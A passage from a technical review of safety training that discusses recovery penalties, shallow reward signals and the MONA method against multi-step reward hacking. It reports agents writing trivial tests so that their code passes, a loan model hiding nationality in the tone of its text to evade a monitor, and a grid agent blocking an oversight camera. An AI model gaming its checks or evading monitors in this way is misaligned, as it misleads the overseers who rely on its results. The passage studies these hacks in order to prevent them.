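Young's proposed remedy adds a penalty for failing to recover. The developer chooses a set 𝓡 of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", and a collection Q of harmful beginnings. The extra term in the loss is

$$\mu\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim Q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big(1 - \pi_\theta(\mathcal{R} \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where μ is the strength of the penalty and γ makes it weaker at later positions. The beginnings come from Q, so the model practises recovering from them even if it would no longer write them itself.

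For a prefix beyond the harm horizon, Young derives the best probability of a recovery token exactly. If the base model gives it probability p₀, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(\mathcal{R} \mid s_t) = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{t-1}\Big)$$

The penalty adds μγ^{t−1} to the log-odds. With p₀ = 0.01, μ = 5 and γ = 1, the probability rises to 0.60 at every position. The whole-answer scorer gives the same number because it also shifts the log-odds, by w. With γ = 0.99, the probability at token 100 is only 0.06. If the base model gives recovery a probability of one in a million, the shift has to be about 13.8 to reach one half, which would also pull the model far from its starting point.

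The remedy combines two changes that developers could make separately: starting training from harmful beginnings and rewarding recovery directly. If the scorer already recognizes recovery, the first change may be enough, so it isn't clear that the objective has to change. The direct reward also goes to a word like "Sorry" rather than to a safe continuation, so a model could write the word and carry on as before. Young acknowledges that stopping partway can sometimes be worse than finishing an answer and adding context.

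### How much of the judgment is in the opening?

Whether a real scorer takes account of later text is an empirical question. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, provide indirect evidence. They cut both answers in each preference pair down to the first part, trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on what was left, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent:

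| Training data and test | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, overall | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Skywork, safety | 82.2 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 80.3 |
| UltraFeedback, overall | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| UltraFeedback, safety | 74.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 73.8 | 67.6 |
| RLHFlow, overall | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
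| RLHFlow, safety | 67.3 | 66.2 | 64.4 | 59.9 | 60.8 |

Discarding the second half of every answer did little harm on any of the three datasets. Keeping only the first quarter lowered safety accuracy by just 2 points on Skywork and by about 6 or 7 points on the other two datasets. On Skywork, it lowered accuracy on ordinary chat much more, from 81% to 60%. The large improvement on RLHFlow with half the text came mainly from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 60% to 84%, so it is weak evidence about safety.

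Training the policy gave a similar result. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the Skywork pairs and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a standard model, after adjusting for length. The win rate was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full answers, and 25.2% after training on only the first half of each answer. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.1%, no improvement over the rate before training.

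These results show that the opening often predicts which answer people preferred. This is a weaker claim than a harm horizon, which requires that nothing after the opening could change the verdict. A good writer may open and finish well, so the opening could predict the label without determining it. Half of an answer can also be hundreds of tokens long, far more than the few tokens where safety training makes its largest changes.

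The experiments suggest how a reward model could come to score answers mostly by their openings. If the opening predicts the label in nearly all the training pairs, the model can fit those pairs without learning how much a later change of course should affect the score. Young lists as a limitation that a learned reward model may have a harm horizon (a point after which the text barely affects its score) even though real harm has none. Developers could reduce the problem by including pairs of answers that share a harmful opening and differ only in whether they later turn away from the harm.

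### Later tokens may already be predictable

Young's theorem is about training on scored samples, but developers also teach refusals by having the model imitate written examples. In imitation training, every token has its own target, so a score already settled by earlier tokens can't explain why later tokens change little.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for imitation and for DPO. They say that a model has autoregressive consistency if, after some position, it gives the next token of the example a probability above 1 − ε, for any small ε. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already continue it, so there is almost nothing left to learn. If C limits how strongly the parameters affect the model's raw token scores, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at these positions is smaller than

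$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

At ε = 0.01, this is 0.14C.

To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues used 256 harmful instructions, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions for both kinds of answer, but levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a soft version of their assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many phrasings are possible.

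It is still far from what the theorem requires. At ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which no longer rules anything out. When a model imitates a token it gives probability p, the gradient on that token's logit is 1 − p. If p rises from 0.1 at the start of an answer to 0.5 later on, the gradient falls only from 0.9 to 0.5, and later tokens far outnumber early ones. Predictability can therefore account for some of the concentration, but these measurements don't show that it accounts for most of it.

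The theorem about complete training runs also requires a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of steps, which limits the total distance the parameters can move. So it shows that later tokens change little during a sufficiently small amount of training, but it doesn't establish what happens after more training.

Bach and colleagues give a third explanation, based on the structure of the loss. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they have shorter chains of dependencies, and that early tokens influence all later predictions. The first argument is doubtful for imitation, because each token has its own loss term and its prediction passes through the same number of network layers at every position. The second doesn't imply that early predictions get more training, since the later loss terms train the model to predict later tokens. Bach and colleagues define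 a measure of the gradient at each position but report no values, so their explanation remains untested.

They also count base-favored tokens, which have a higher probability under the base model than under the trained one, and treat them as signs of unfinished safety training. On harmful requests there were about 45 of them at the first few positions and 35 from position 15 onward, compared with 30 and 25 on harmless requests. But a lower probability under the trained model is itself a change, and the count is highest where the model changed most, so it looks more like another measure of change than of what training failed to finish. Most of these tokens were punctuation and formatting, and the two models came from different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.

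The accounts by Young and by Lyu and colleagues can both be right, because they cover different kinds of training. If a model is unsure how to phrase the last sentence of a refusal and every phrasing is harmless, training on a harm score gives those tokens zero gradient on average, while training the model to imitate an example still affects them. Qi and colleagues also found that the KL divergence between a DPO-trained model and its pre-DPO version was highest in the early tokens. That training covered general preferences, so the cause of this pattern is not specific to harm.

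### When early steps prepare a reward hack

The opposite problem arises when later reward reaches an early step but should not. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step reward hacks from multi-step ones, which need at least two steps to work.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader gives thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.7. The program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones:

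| Tests | Grade for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total credit for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training favors the trivial tests because writing them leads to more reward. The credit assignment is accurate, but the developer rewarded the wrong thing. A better critic or more continuations from each prefix would only lead training to the hack sooner. Earlier tokens inherit credit in the same way within a single answer, so a score computed only on the final output also shapes the reasoning before it.

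Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose to cut this link. Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary training chooses the action at step i to maximize all the reward from that step on, whereas MONA uses only two terms that belong to the step itself:

$$\text{Ordinary: } \; r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

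Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task without seeing what it leads to. A step is usually a whole turn, so all the tokens in it still share credit for its result. In the example, MONA compares 0.8 with 0.7 and favors the thorough tests, even if the overseer doesn't know that trivial tests would make a hack possible.

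### Three test environments

The researchers built three environments in which ordinary training leads to a multi-step reward hack. In the two that involve language models, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether they credited the first step with later reward.

In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. Another language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The model earned reward when its solution passed these tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and its measured reward rose while its score on a separate set of good tests stayed low. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the score on the separate tests was higher. The researchers ran each method ten times.

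In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, although the monitor almost never penalized it. It had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities and to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the same change didn't affect its performance.

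The third environment was a simple grid world with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one block into the hole, after which the camera would end the episode. But it could collect the reward twice by first pushing a block in front of the camera and then getting both blocks into the hole. An agent that optimized one step at a time, with approval based on the intended behavior, pushed in one block. Agents that optimized over longer horizons learned to block the camera.

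The good tests in MONA's coding experiment probably depended partly on a grader that happened to score thorough tests higher. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests, since they are correct and easy to write. If the grader had looked only at correctness, both kinds of test would have received the same reward, and training would not have pushed the model towards the thorough ones. Lindner replied that the grader probably had a slight bias towards more comprehensive tests, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Ordinary training used the same grader and still produced the hack, so the comparison does show the effect of cutting off later reward.

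MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected output for each test, which takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues expect such hacks to be easier to notice if developers keep each step small enough to evaluate. They also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The proof covers only the incentives that training creates, so a model may still pursue a longer plan for other reasons. For instance, the same parameters produce every step, so a habit learned in one step could carry over to another.

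### The cost, and where the foresight comes from

Because MONA ignores later reward, it will almost always collect less of it than ordinary training. This didn't matter in the coding task, where the reward was a poor measure of success, but when the reward is accurate, collecting less of it means performing worse. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer who didn't see the point of such a move wouldn't approve of it. The researchers therefore advise against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, and present it as preparation for systems whose strategies people can no longer check.

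Developers can compromise by crediting each action with rewards from only a limited number of later steps. In the grid world, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the approval was noisier, but a long enough horizon brought the hack back.

Filan thinks the Go example overstates the loss in ability, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggests measuring the loss by training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and seeing how far it surpasses that player. Lindner expects models trained with such methods to become much more capable than the overseer, since recognizing a good idea is easier than coming up with one.

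A deeper objection is that the overseer has to supply the foresight that MONA removes. If the overseer's approval perfectly predicted later reward, adding it to the immediate reward would give exactly the quantity that ordinary training maximizes, and the hack would return. A critic at λ = 0 comes close to such a prediction because it learns from outcomes. All of MONA's protection therefore comes from the difference between what the overseer approves and what earns reward.

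This rules out several common ways to score individual steps, including process reward models whose labels come from sampled continuations. Farquhar and colleagues tested a related case in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of a model read the rewritten application, and based the approval on its decision. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, because the frozen model could infer it from the tone.

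Outcomes can also influence a human overseer's approval. Filan discusses a 2020 argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that an overseer who judges a step by imagining where it leads may like the imagined result and miss how it came about. Filan concludes that the danger is an overseer who foresees a hack's high reward but not how the hack works, and so approves its first step. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward, or who sees how the hack works, won't approve that step. Lindner thinks this problem is uncommon when a person reasons through a plan, but agrees that it could happen with a prediction market, where some traders may notice that a hack will succeed and bet on it. He says the team has no general answer to how developers should design the approval.
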